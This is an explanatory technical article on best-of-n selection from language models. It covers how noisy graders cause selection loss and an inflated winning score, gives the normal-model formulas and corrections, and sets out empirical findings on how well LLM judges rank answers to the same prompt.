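# Best-of-n selection with noisy graders and with models that grade their own work

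## What best-of-n selection is and what it can lose

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. A language model generates text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs, some better than others. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n candidate answers to one prompt, a grader scores each one, and the user receives the candidate with the highest score. With n = 1, this is ordinary use of the model.

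Because graders make errors, the selected answer is on average worse than the best of the n candidates, and it is also worse than its score suggests. These two shortfalls differ in size and need different remedies.

Best-of-n selection is used most directly when a model answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this reranking, where a scoring model that could have been used as a training target sorts finished answers instead. A current example is the data-analysis system in *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026). Several copies of a model each write and run a Python script to answer the same question about a table, and a second stage picks one result. On a benchmark of 246 questions, the share of correct answers rose from 39% for a single run to 71%. The system can also discard all the results and try again, so selection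 alone does not account for the whole gain.

Developers also use the method to make training data, keeping only the top-scoring outputs and fine-tuning the model on them. *BrowserAgent* (2025) applies this to models that browse the web. Researchers also use the method to test graders. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) measures how often the top-scoring solution is correct when between 8 and 128 are generated for each mathematics problem.

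In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) credit Nichols and colleagues with a "sample-and-rank" method for storytelling in 2020. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) selected among as many as 2,048 summaries to compare scoring methods. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied best-of-n to a question-answering model built on GPT-3. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time.

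### The procedure and its notation

Three steps make up the method.

1. The generator, which is the model that writes the candidates, produces n answers to one prompt. In the standard form the draws are independent: each comes from the same probabilities and none depends on the others.
2. The grader gives candidate i a score sᵢ.
3. The procedure returns the candidate with the highest score. Call its number k. If several candidates tie for the top, a random draw among them decides.

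Some systems deliberately give up the independence in the first step. Picariello and colleagues give every copy of their model except the first a different persona, so that the candidates are not all based on the same interpretation of the question.

The compute needed to generate candidates grows in proportion to n. The highest score also rises with n, but each extra candidate adds less, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. Whether the answers improve along with the scores depends on the grader.

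### Three kinds of grader

A *reward model* is a model trained to turn a prompt and an answer into a single number. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on the choices of people who saw two summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The model learned to output numbers whose difference gives the log odds that a person prefers the first summary. Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 for the first summary means about 73%. Because comparisons don't determine where zero lies, the researchers set it by convention afterwards, so that human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average.

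The second kind, usually called a *judge*, is a general language model that is given the candidates and instructions for rating them. It needs no separate training. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate each answer from 0 to 100. A judge can also compare answers two at a time, as Picariello and colleagues do in a knockout tournament that runs until two candidates remain.

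A *verifier* grades an answer as right or wrong. It can be a set of tests for computer code, a program that checks each step of a formal mathematical proof, or a trained model. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to output the probability that a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, then drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest probability. They had labelled the training solutions only by whether the final number was right, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. A verifier can therefore make grading errors. A test suite also makes them, because it passes faulty code if no test triggers the fault.

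### True quality and the measures of loss

The *true quality* of a candidate, qᵢ, is how good it is by the standard that matters. The score sᵢ is an estimate of qᵢ, and the grading error is eᵢ = sᵢ − qᵢ. In practice, nobody observes true quality directly, so experimenters substitute a reference such as a known correct answer, human preferences or a stronger grader. Landesberg calls this reference the "oracle" and acknowledges that his stored labels are still proxies for true quality.

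Take four candidates on a ten-point scale:

| Candidate | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

Candidate 2 has the highest score, so the procedure returns it. Candidate 1 was better.

The *selection loss* is the true quality of the best candidate minus the true quality of the selected one, here 8 − 7 = 1. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the grader gives the best candidate the highest score, however wrong the scores are otherwise.

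The *winner's overestimate* is the selected candidate's score minus its true quality, sₖ − qₖ, here 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. It can be negative in a single case, but it tends to be positive. This tendency is called the winner's curse or, in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The four errors in the table add up to zero, so this grader's scores are neither too high nor too low overall. But a high score can come from high quality or from a positive error, and picking the highest score favours both. Here the selected candidate has the largest positive error of the four.

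*Valuing Winners* (2026) collects different definitions of the winner's curse, including the top estimate minus the value of the option that is truly best. In the example, this is 8.5 − 8 = 0.5, which equals the overestimate of 1.5 minus the selection loss of 1. The result can be near zero even when the overestimate and the selection loss are both large, because they cancel, so it is better to keep them separate.

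A selection loss of 1 is serious if the candidates differ by 2 points and trivial if they differ by 50. *Recovery* corrects for this. It is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the grader achieves:

recovery = (quality of the selected − average quality) / (quality of the best − average quality)

The four true qualities average 6, which is the expected quality of a random pick. Perfect selection would give 8 and the grader's pick has quality 7, so recovery is (7 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 50%. If the procedure had returned candidate 4, recovery would have been −100%, worse than picking at random. Over many prompts, Landesberg averages each of the three qualities before taking the ratio, which avoids dividing by zero on prompts where all candidates are equally good.

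The last measure is the *probability of selecting the best*, the share of prompts on which the top-scoring candidate is truly the best. Landesberg reports it as top-1 accuracy. A random pick from four candidates of different quality achieves 25%. The measure is easy to understand but crude, because it counts returning candidate 2, which loses 1 point, as the same failure as returning candidate 4, which loses 4.

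### Three failures that look alike

A user who gets a bad answer from best-of-n cannot tell from the answer what went wrong. There are three possibilities.

**None of the candidates is good enough.** Suppose the user needs an answer of quality 9 and the best of the four candidates is an 8. A flawless grader would return the 8, with a selection loss of zero. Only a better generator or more draws can help. If each draw has a 10% chance of being good enough, at least one of ten succeeds 65% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, a model of that time solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Taking the highest score always returns a candidate, even when none is good enough, so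 Picariello and colleagues added a final check that can reject every candidate and start a new round.

Selection loss measures only the quality lost when the grader passes over a better candidate. More samples make a correct answer more likely to be available but don't ensure that the grader picks it, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out. The gap is easiest to see in tasks where answers are either right or wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average quality of the best candidate is the coverage, the average quality of the selected candidate is the accuracy that users experience, and the average selection loss is coverage minus accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* found that extra coverage turned directly into extra accuracy where a program could check the answers, as in coding and formal proofs. Without such a check, majority voting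 and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples.

**The winning score overstates how good the answer is.** This winner's overestimate does harm when someone relies on the score, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to use or whether a system has improved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These systems reused the same questions every round, so the figures measure an overestimate that could build up over many rounds, not one from a single best-of-n selection. The problem also occurs outside language models. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026),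 in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on an evaluation method that the winner's curse makes too optimistic.

The last two failures, selection loss and overestimation, are separate, because shifting every score by the same amount changes only the overestimate. Adding 2 to every score in the example gives 9.0, 10.5, 7.5 and 5.0. Candidate 2 still wins and the selection loss is still 1, but the overestimate grows from 1.5 to 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 from the original scores gives candidate 2 a winning score of 7.0, which is its true quality. The overestimate is then zero, but the selection loss is still 1 because the user still gets the second-best answer.

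This works because the choice depends only on differences between scores, and adding the same constant to every score leaves those differences unchanged. More generally, Stiennon and colleagues point out that best-of-n is unaffected by any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. Recalibrating a grader, which means mapping its scores onto a more accurate scale, can therefore correct an overestimate without changing the selection. When Landesberg applied order-preserving recalibration to five judges, it raised the overall correlation between scores and reference labels by about 23% on average and lowered recovery by about 0.3 percentage points.

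The constant has to be the same for every candidate. If the grader adds 2 points only to candidate 1, say because it is longer, candidate 1 wins with 9.0, which happens to correct the choice. Adding 2 points to candidate 4, the worst answer, would not have changed the choice, but adding 6 would have made it win.

### Mean, standard deviation, correlation and the normal distribution

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The *standard deviation* measures how far values typically lie from their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance. The true qualities in the example differ from their mean of 6 by 2, 1, −1 and −2, so the squared distances average 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. The standard deviation of the four grading errors is about 1.1.

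*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Here it is the average product of each candidate's difference from the mean score and its difference from the mean quality, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. When the candidates are all answers to the same prompt, it is called the *within-prompt correlation*. In the example it is 0.86. Most people would consider a grader with that correlation good, but it still missed the best candidate. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the correlation nor which candidate is chosen.

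The *normal distribution* is the bell-shaped curve that describes many sums of small independent influences, and it is fully determined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Extreme values are rare in a single draw but more likely in the largest of several. According to Hu and Tang, the largest of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of sixteen is 1.77 above. So if four candidates were equally good and the grader's errors were normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score would exceed its quality by 1.03 points on average. The selection loss would still be zero, because any other choice would have been equally good.

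## How much quality is lost when grading errors are random and equal

When candidates differ in quality, grading errors reduce the quality of the selected candidate on average, by an amount that depends on how far apart the candidates are and how large the errors are. If quality and error are both normally distributed, short formulas give the selection loss, the recovery and the winner's overestimate for any number of candidates.

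### The normal model

Suppose each candidate's true quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. The grader adds an error to each candidate's quality. The errors all come from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and are independent of each other and of the candidates' quality. (This s is different from sᵢ, the score of candidate i.) t is small when the generator's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, and s is large when the grader is noisy.

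The formulas follow in four steps.

1. *The spread of the scores.* The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The scores therefore have variance t² + s² and standard deviation √(t² + s²).
2. *The correlation.* Score and quality vary together only because the score contains the quality, so the average product of their differences from the mean is t². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives r = t² / (t√(t² + s²)) = t / √(t² + s²). This is the within-prompt correlation. Its square, r² = t² / (t² + s²), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality.
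3. *What a score reveals.* If two normal quantities have correlation r, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the average has an expected quality r × z standard deviations above the average. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, use the same property to work out the average quality of whatever passes a noisy test.
4. *The top of n.* Let eₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (It is a fixed number for each n, not the error of a candidate.) The best candidate then has an expected quality of m + t eₙ. The highest score is on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean score, so by step 3 the selected candidate has an expected quality of m + r t eₙ.

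Subtraction and division give the three measures:

- selection loss = (1 − r) t eₙ
- recovery = r t eₙ / (t eₙ) = r
- winner's overestimate = √(t² + s²) eₙ − r t eₙ = eₙ s² / √(t² + s²)

No simple exact formula exists for eₙ, but statisticians have tabulated it. For n = 64, a polynomial from the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.34, as does the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ from the journal article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

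The table applies the formulas to a grader whose errors are as large as the real differences between candidates (t = s = 1, so r = 0.71). "Best" and "selected" are distances above the average candidate. Discrepancies of 0.01 are due to rounding.

| n | eₙ | Best | Selected | Selection loss | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
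| 16 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 1.66 |

With 16 candidates, the best one is on average 1.77 above the mean, and the user gets one that is 1.25 above it. The winning score is 2.50 above the mean, so it overstates the chosen candidate's quality by 1.25. A perfect grader would need about six candidates to reach 1.25, because e₆ is 1.27, so the noisy grader's errors in effect waste about ten of the 16. With 64 candidates they waste about 51, because a perfect grader would do as well with 13.

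### More candidates or a better grader

As n increases, the selection loss and the quality of the selected candidate grow in the same proportion, so recovery equals r at every n. A grader with a within-prompt correlation of 0.71 achieves 71% of the possible gain whether it chooses from 2 candidates or 64. As long as r is positive, each extra candidate raises the expected quality of the answer, but by less than the one before.

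Recovery stays constant because of the normal distribution, and this doesn't hold for selection in general. If answers are either right or wrong and the errors are normal, recovery climbs towards 100% as n grows, because the highest scores come almost entirely from right answers. If the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, recovery can fall as n grows.

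Unlike recovery, the probability of selecting the best candidate falls as n grows, approaching 1/n, the chance of a random pick, for any r below 1. With two candidates it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 75% for r = 0.71. In the simulations of *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a grader needed a correlation of about 0.58 to have a 50% chance of finding the best of 4 candidates, 0.83 for the best of 16 and 0.90 for the best of 64. A developer who used only this measure would conclude that the grader gets worse as candidates are added, even though the answers it selects get better. The grader misses the best candidate more often because there are more close rivals, but choosing one of them loses little quality.

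The next table isolates the effect of noise by varying s while keeping n = 16 and t = 1. The last column gives the number of candidates a perfect grader would need to get about the same quality.

| s | Recovery (r) | Selected | Selection loss | Overestimate | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 3.16 | 3 |
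| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 5.03 | 2 |

The selection loss is at most 1.77, which is the loss when the grader's scores are pure noise and it picks at random. The overestimate grows without limit as the grader gets noisier, because the winning score keeps rising. With s = 3, the winner scores 5.6 above the average candidate but is 0.56 better.

According to the formulas, halving the errors from s = 1 to s = 0.5 with 16 candidates raises the selected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. A developer who left the errors at s = 1 would need about 48 candidates to get the same improvement. Which option is cheaper depends on what generation and grading cost, but adding candidates becomes a less attractive option as n grows, because eₙ rises so slowly.

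### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

In the example with t = s = 1, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real. The same holds for every candidate in that example, winner or not. From step 3, a candidate with score x has an expected quality of

m + r²(x − m)

and r² is one half when t = s. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*: whatever has an extreme measured value tends to have a less extreme true value. It applies at the bottom too, where a candidate with a very low score is on average better than the score suggests. Nothing pulls the candidates towards the middle. An extreme score is simply more likely when quality and error point the same way.

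Smith and Winkler explained how the unbiased grader in this model can still produce an overestimate. For a candidate of given true quality, the grader's errors average zero. But a person choosing between candidates knows only their scores, and among candidates with high scores the errors average more than zero. A reader of the forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* considered this passage on "proper conditioning" the crucial point of the paper.

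Smith and Winkler also simulated how the disappointment depends on the differences between the options. They took three options whose true values were evenly spaced and estimated each with an error of standard deviation 1. The published disappointment figures were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

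| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The corrected figures fall much more slowly. With a gap of 2, the choice is right 92% of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average. A decision maker can therefore usually pick the right option and still overstate its value. This is consistent with the normal formula, in which the overestimate shrinks as t grows relative to s. When the candidates are far apart in quality, the errors have little effect on which one wins.

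### Correcting the reported score

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction. The decision maker specifies a prior distribution, which describes how true values vary before any estimates are made, and how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed estimates to give a posterior distribution for each true value. The decision maker then ranks the options by their posterior means and reports those means instead of the raw estimates.

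In the normal model the posterior mean is m + r²(x − m), as above. This correction, called shrinkage, moves every score towards the mean by the same proportion. For the four candidates in the earlier table, the mean quality is 6, the variance of quality is 2.5 and the variance of the errors is 1.125, so r² = 2.5 / 3.625 = 0.69.

| Candidate | True quality | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
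| 1 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The correction lowers the winning score from 8.5 to 7.7, closer to the true 7. But candidate 2 still wins, because shrinking every score by the same proportion preserves their order. Averaged over many prompts, the correction shrinks the winning score from m + √(t² + s²) eₙ to m + r t eₙ, which is exactly the expected quality of the selected candidate. The selection loss remains (1 − r) t eₙ.

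Reprocessing the scores cannot reduce the selection loss in this model, because the candidate with the highest score already has the highest expected quality. Only new information about the candidates or better candidates would help. When some scores are less reliable than others, ranking candidates by expected quality can give a different order from ranking them by score, because quality estimates based on less reliable scores shrink more toward the mean.

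If the prior is right, picking the highest of the corrected estimates does not bring the original bias back. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, because the correction only produces new estimates to choose from. But a posterior mean is correct on average given the scores, and the choice depends only on the scores, so choosing adds no further bias. Shrinking the scores a second time would make the reported estimate too low.

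The proviso matters more than the objection because developers aren't given the values of m, t and s. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that a correction based on the wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. With 16 candidates and t = s = 1, as before, the winner's score is 2.50 above the mean and its quality is 1.25 above. A developer who believes that t is 2 multiplies the 2.50 by 0.8 and reports 2.00, which removes only two fifths of the overestimate. A developer who believes that t is 0.5 multiplies it by 0.2 and reports 0.50, which is 0.75 too low.

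Researchers in other fields have found ways to need less of this knowledge. The genetics survey *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method based on Tweedie's formula, which does without the prior. In units where the normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

expected true value = z + d/dz log p(z)

where z is the estimate and p(z) describes how common estimates of that size are. In the upper tail, higher estimates are rarer, so the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. If the true values are normal, the result is the same shrinkage as before. The user still has to know the size of the errors and needs many estimates to work out the shape of p(z). A genetic study has a great many variants to learn from, whereas 16 scores on one prompt are too few, and a developer would have to pool scores from many prompts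 and assume that they are alike.

Mudd et al. (2025) address the same bias in online experiments, where companies use one set of data both to choose a change to a website and to estimate its effect. They find that the bias increases with sampling noise and decreases as the true effect grows. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

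### A bound that needs no model of quality

A developer who knows the size of the grading errors but nothing about how quality varies can still limit the overestimate. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give the bound

average overestimate ≤ s√(2 ln n)

Each error eᵢ must have mean zero and be *sub-Gaussian* with parameter s, meaning that E[exp(λeᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every real number λ, where E is the average. Roughly, the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The true qualities can have any distribution.

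The proof has two parts. First, the overestimate is the error of the selected candidate, and that error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors. It remains to bound the average of the largest error. For any positive λ,

exp(λ E[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max eᵢ)] ≤ E[exp(λe₁)] + … + E[exp(λeₙ)] ≤ n exp(λ²s²/2)

where e₁ to eₙ are here the errors of the n candidates. The left inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, the middle one because the largest of several positive numbers is no bigger than their sum, and the right one by the definition of sub-Gaussian. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max eᵢ] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λs²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n).

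This bound holds even if the errors depend on each other. If they are independent of true quality, the same bound covers the selection loss. The selected candidate scored at least as high as the best one, so the selection loss, which is the difference in their true quality, is at most the selected candidate's error minus the best candidate's error. The best candidate's error averages zero, because quality alone determines which candidate is best. So the average selection loss cannot exceed the average overestimate.

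The bound is loose because it is so general. For n = 16 and s = 1 it is 2.35, while the normal model gives an overestimate of 1.77 for equally good candidates and 1.25 for t = 1. For n = 2 the bound is 1.18, about twice the true maximum of 0.56. If the developer knows only that scores and qualities lie between 0 and 10, the errors are sub-Gaussian with s = 5, and the bound for 16 candidates is 11.8 points, more than the length of the scale.

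The bound can be useful, though, when s has been measured. Tian and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the prompts, tools and control code around an AI agent, and kept a rewrite if it scored well on 48 travel-planning tasks. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and repeated runs of the same version had a standard deviation, s, of 0.023. With 10 to 30 candidates and one run each, the bound on the overestimate is 0.05 to 0.06. This is more than 0.035, the smallest difference the researchers treated as real, so they remeasured three such results before reporting them. Averaging four runs halves s and lowers the bound to 0.025 to 0.030.

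They also ran each accepted version again and used the new score as the baseline for the next round. This removes the overestimate without any prior, because the new errors did not affect the choice. It works only for errors that are drawn anew at each measurement. Tian and colleagues separately tested whether the improvement carried over to other tasks, using 72 tasks that were not used in the selection.

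### Whether less noise is always better

In the normal model, a smaller s always raises the expected quality of the selected candidate, since it raises r and doesn't change t or eₙ. Lu and Smits show that this holds far more generally when an evaluator accepts a fixed fraction of a population, such as the top 10%. Scaling down the same errors never lowers the share of accepted candidates that meet any given standard of quality. Quality and error don't have to be normally distributed, and they can be correlated.

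The same result holds for best-of-n, which keeps one candidate in n. A candidate's chance of winning depends only on n and on its score's percentile in the distribution of all scores. Best-of-n is therefore a weighted average of rules such as "take the top 5%" and "take the top 10%", with weights that do not depend on the noise. If less noise improves each of those rules, it also improves best-of-n.

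The theorem covers making a given kind of error larger or smaller. Adding a second, different source of noise changes the shape of the error distribution as well as the size of the errors, and Lu and Smits cite examples from Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) in which this helps.

The result also breaks down when the cutoff is fixed instead of the number. Suppose a developer keeps every answer that scores above a certain value, however many that is. Take t = 1 and a lenient cutoff of 1.64 below the mean, which 95% of answers would pass if the grader made no errors. From Lu and Smits's formulas:

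| | No noise | Noise with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers kept | 95% | 88% |
| Average quality of those kept, above the mean | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Quality above the cutoff, summed over kept answers, per answer generated | 1.67 | 1.59 |

The noisier grader keeps better answers on average. Because the cutoff is low, far more answers lie above it than below, so noise makes the grader wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepts. Most of the wrongly rejected answers are below average, so removing them raises the average of the rest. But they were good enough to keep, and losing them lowers the total in the last row of the table. That total can never rise as the noise grows, whatever the distributions.

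When errors are normal and independent of quality, noise raises the average quality of the answers kept only if more than about 80% of answers would pass a perfect grader. Even then, the average falls again after a peak, which in this example is 0.18, at s = 1.7. If the cutoff is at the mean, so that half of the answers would pass a perfect grader, adding noise with s = 1 lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.56. If errors tend to be more positive for better answers, noise can raise the average whenever more than half of the answers would pass a perfect grader.

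Developers sometimes combine the two rules. To collect training data for the smaller of their two main models, Tian and colleagues ran the agent eight times on each task and kept the three best runs, but only those that scored above 0.5. If a developer chooses a grader for such a filter by the average quality of the runs that pass, they could pick the noisier one. They would also need to count the good runs that each grader discards.

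## How well language-model judges choose among answers to one prompt

Developers usually check a judge by computing the correlation between its scores and reference labels over a whole dataset. This correlation can be high even if the judge is useless for best-of-n selection, because much of it comes from scoring answers to easy prompts higher than answers to hard ones. Selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the within-prompt correlation, which is usually lower.

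### Overall and within-prompt correlation

Take two prompts with two answers each:

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The overall correlation is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse answer both times. The within-prompt correlation is −1 and recovery is −100%.

To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg splits each score into the average score for the prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. He splits each reference label in the same way. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the overall correlation is

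r(overall) = r(between) × √(b b′) + r(within) × √((1 − b)(1 − b′))

Here r(between) is the correlation between the prompt averages, and r(within) is the correlation between the deviations. The share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts is b for the scores and b′ for the labels.

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four answers. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. The correlation between the judge's scores and the labels was 0.47 overall and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

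With these figures, the first term of the formula is 0.41 and the second is 0.06. If the judge could not tell apart answers to the same prompt, its overall correlation would still have been 0.41. If it had ranked them perfectly, with deviations exactly proportional to those of the labels, the correlation would have been only 0.63. Overall correlation, the usual check, therefore barely measures how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt, which is the ability that selection needs.

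The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations is smaller where prompts differ less. Landesberg also tested 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, labelled right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in those labels lay between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

*UniScale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between a verifier's scores and correctness, computed over 105,840 answers to 210 questions, and concludes that the scores are a stable signal for ranking and selection. They may be, but the decomposition calls this inference into question, because a verifier that only recognised easy questions could also produce a substantial pooled correlation.

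Adding obviously bad answers also makes a judge look better. Landesberg included a fifth answer to each prompt that a model had written to be unhelpful. This raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A test of a judge therefore needs answers as similar to each other as those the judge will have to choose from.

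### Recovery compared with the normal model

In the main test, recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge selected the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. The normal model would predict a recovery of 27%, because recovery in that model equals the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg attributes the 6-point shortfall to ties, to quality that is not normally distributed, and to errors whose size varies with quality, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

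Ties and skewed quality can have this effect together. Suppose four answers have qualities 9, 8, 7 and 0, and the judge scores them 8, 8, 8 and 0. The correlation is 0.98 because the judge scores the one terrible answer far below the rest, but this doesn't help it choose among the other three. It picks one of them at random, so the expected quality is 8 and recovery is only 67%.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

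| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

Recovery is within 6 points of the normal model's prediction for all five, and higher than predicted for Claude Sonnet 4. The normal model is therefore a reasonable first guess here, even with many ties.

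Within-prompt correlation predicted recovery less well on two other datasets, where correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 corresponded to recoveries of 87% and 50%. Landesberg also ran a small test of the most common form of best-of-n, in which all candidates come from one model with the same instructions. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was 2%, a very uncertain figure because the test had only 24 prompts.

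Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is rough at best, because the same calculation predicts 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, yet his main judge recovered 21% at 0.27. A developer who has labels for several answers per prompt can compute recovery directly and doesn't need a threshold.

### Ties

The judge in the main test could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the labels tied in 16.1%. At least two answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts in a sample of 500, so the final choice was almost always a random draw among the top-scoring answers, and the judge could help only by keeping weaker answers out of that draw.

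The judge gave most answers the same few scores, which was a larger problem than the coarse scale that Landesberg blames. If it had spread its scores evenly over 20 values, only about 5% of pairs would have tied. Landesberg's own simulation also supports this. With the noise held fixed, recovery fell only from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 levels, though it fell to 40.8% with five.

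Breaking the ties does not by itself produce good choices. When Landesberg had the judge score every answer five times and averaged the results, ties for the top score fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy on that sample rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adding answer length to a recalibration of the scores also broke ties and raised recovery by an average of 2.6 percentage points across the five judges. But the recalibrated scores agreed less often with the labels about which of two answers was better.

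*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that using finer scales, grading repeatedly and scoring criteria separately each make a verifier better at judging long runs by AI agents, and that this improves best-of-n selection. A finer scale can help only if the judge's extra distinctions reflect real differences in quality.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still pick the better one when it sees them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by having the judge score the answers separately and then compare them directly. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Recovery was inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either recovery figure alone.

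In 3,662 pairs, the judge gave both answers the same score when it graded them separately, although their labels differed. When it compared the two answers directly, it picked one in 97.9% of these pairs and chose the answer with the higher label 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores didn't show.

This advantage did not carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared every candidate with every other:

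| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. In a larger best-of-4 test with 3,741 prompts, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Landesberg concludes that the benefit depends on the judge and the setting. The samples in the strict test are too small to show that comparisons are generally worse for best-of-4, but its result is a reason not to assume that a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets of answers.

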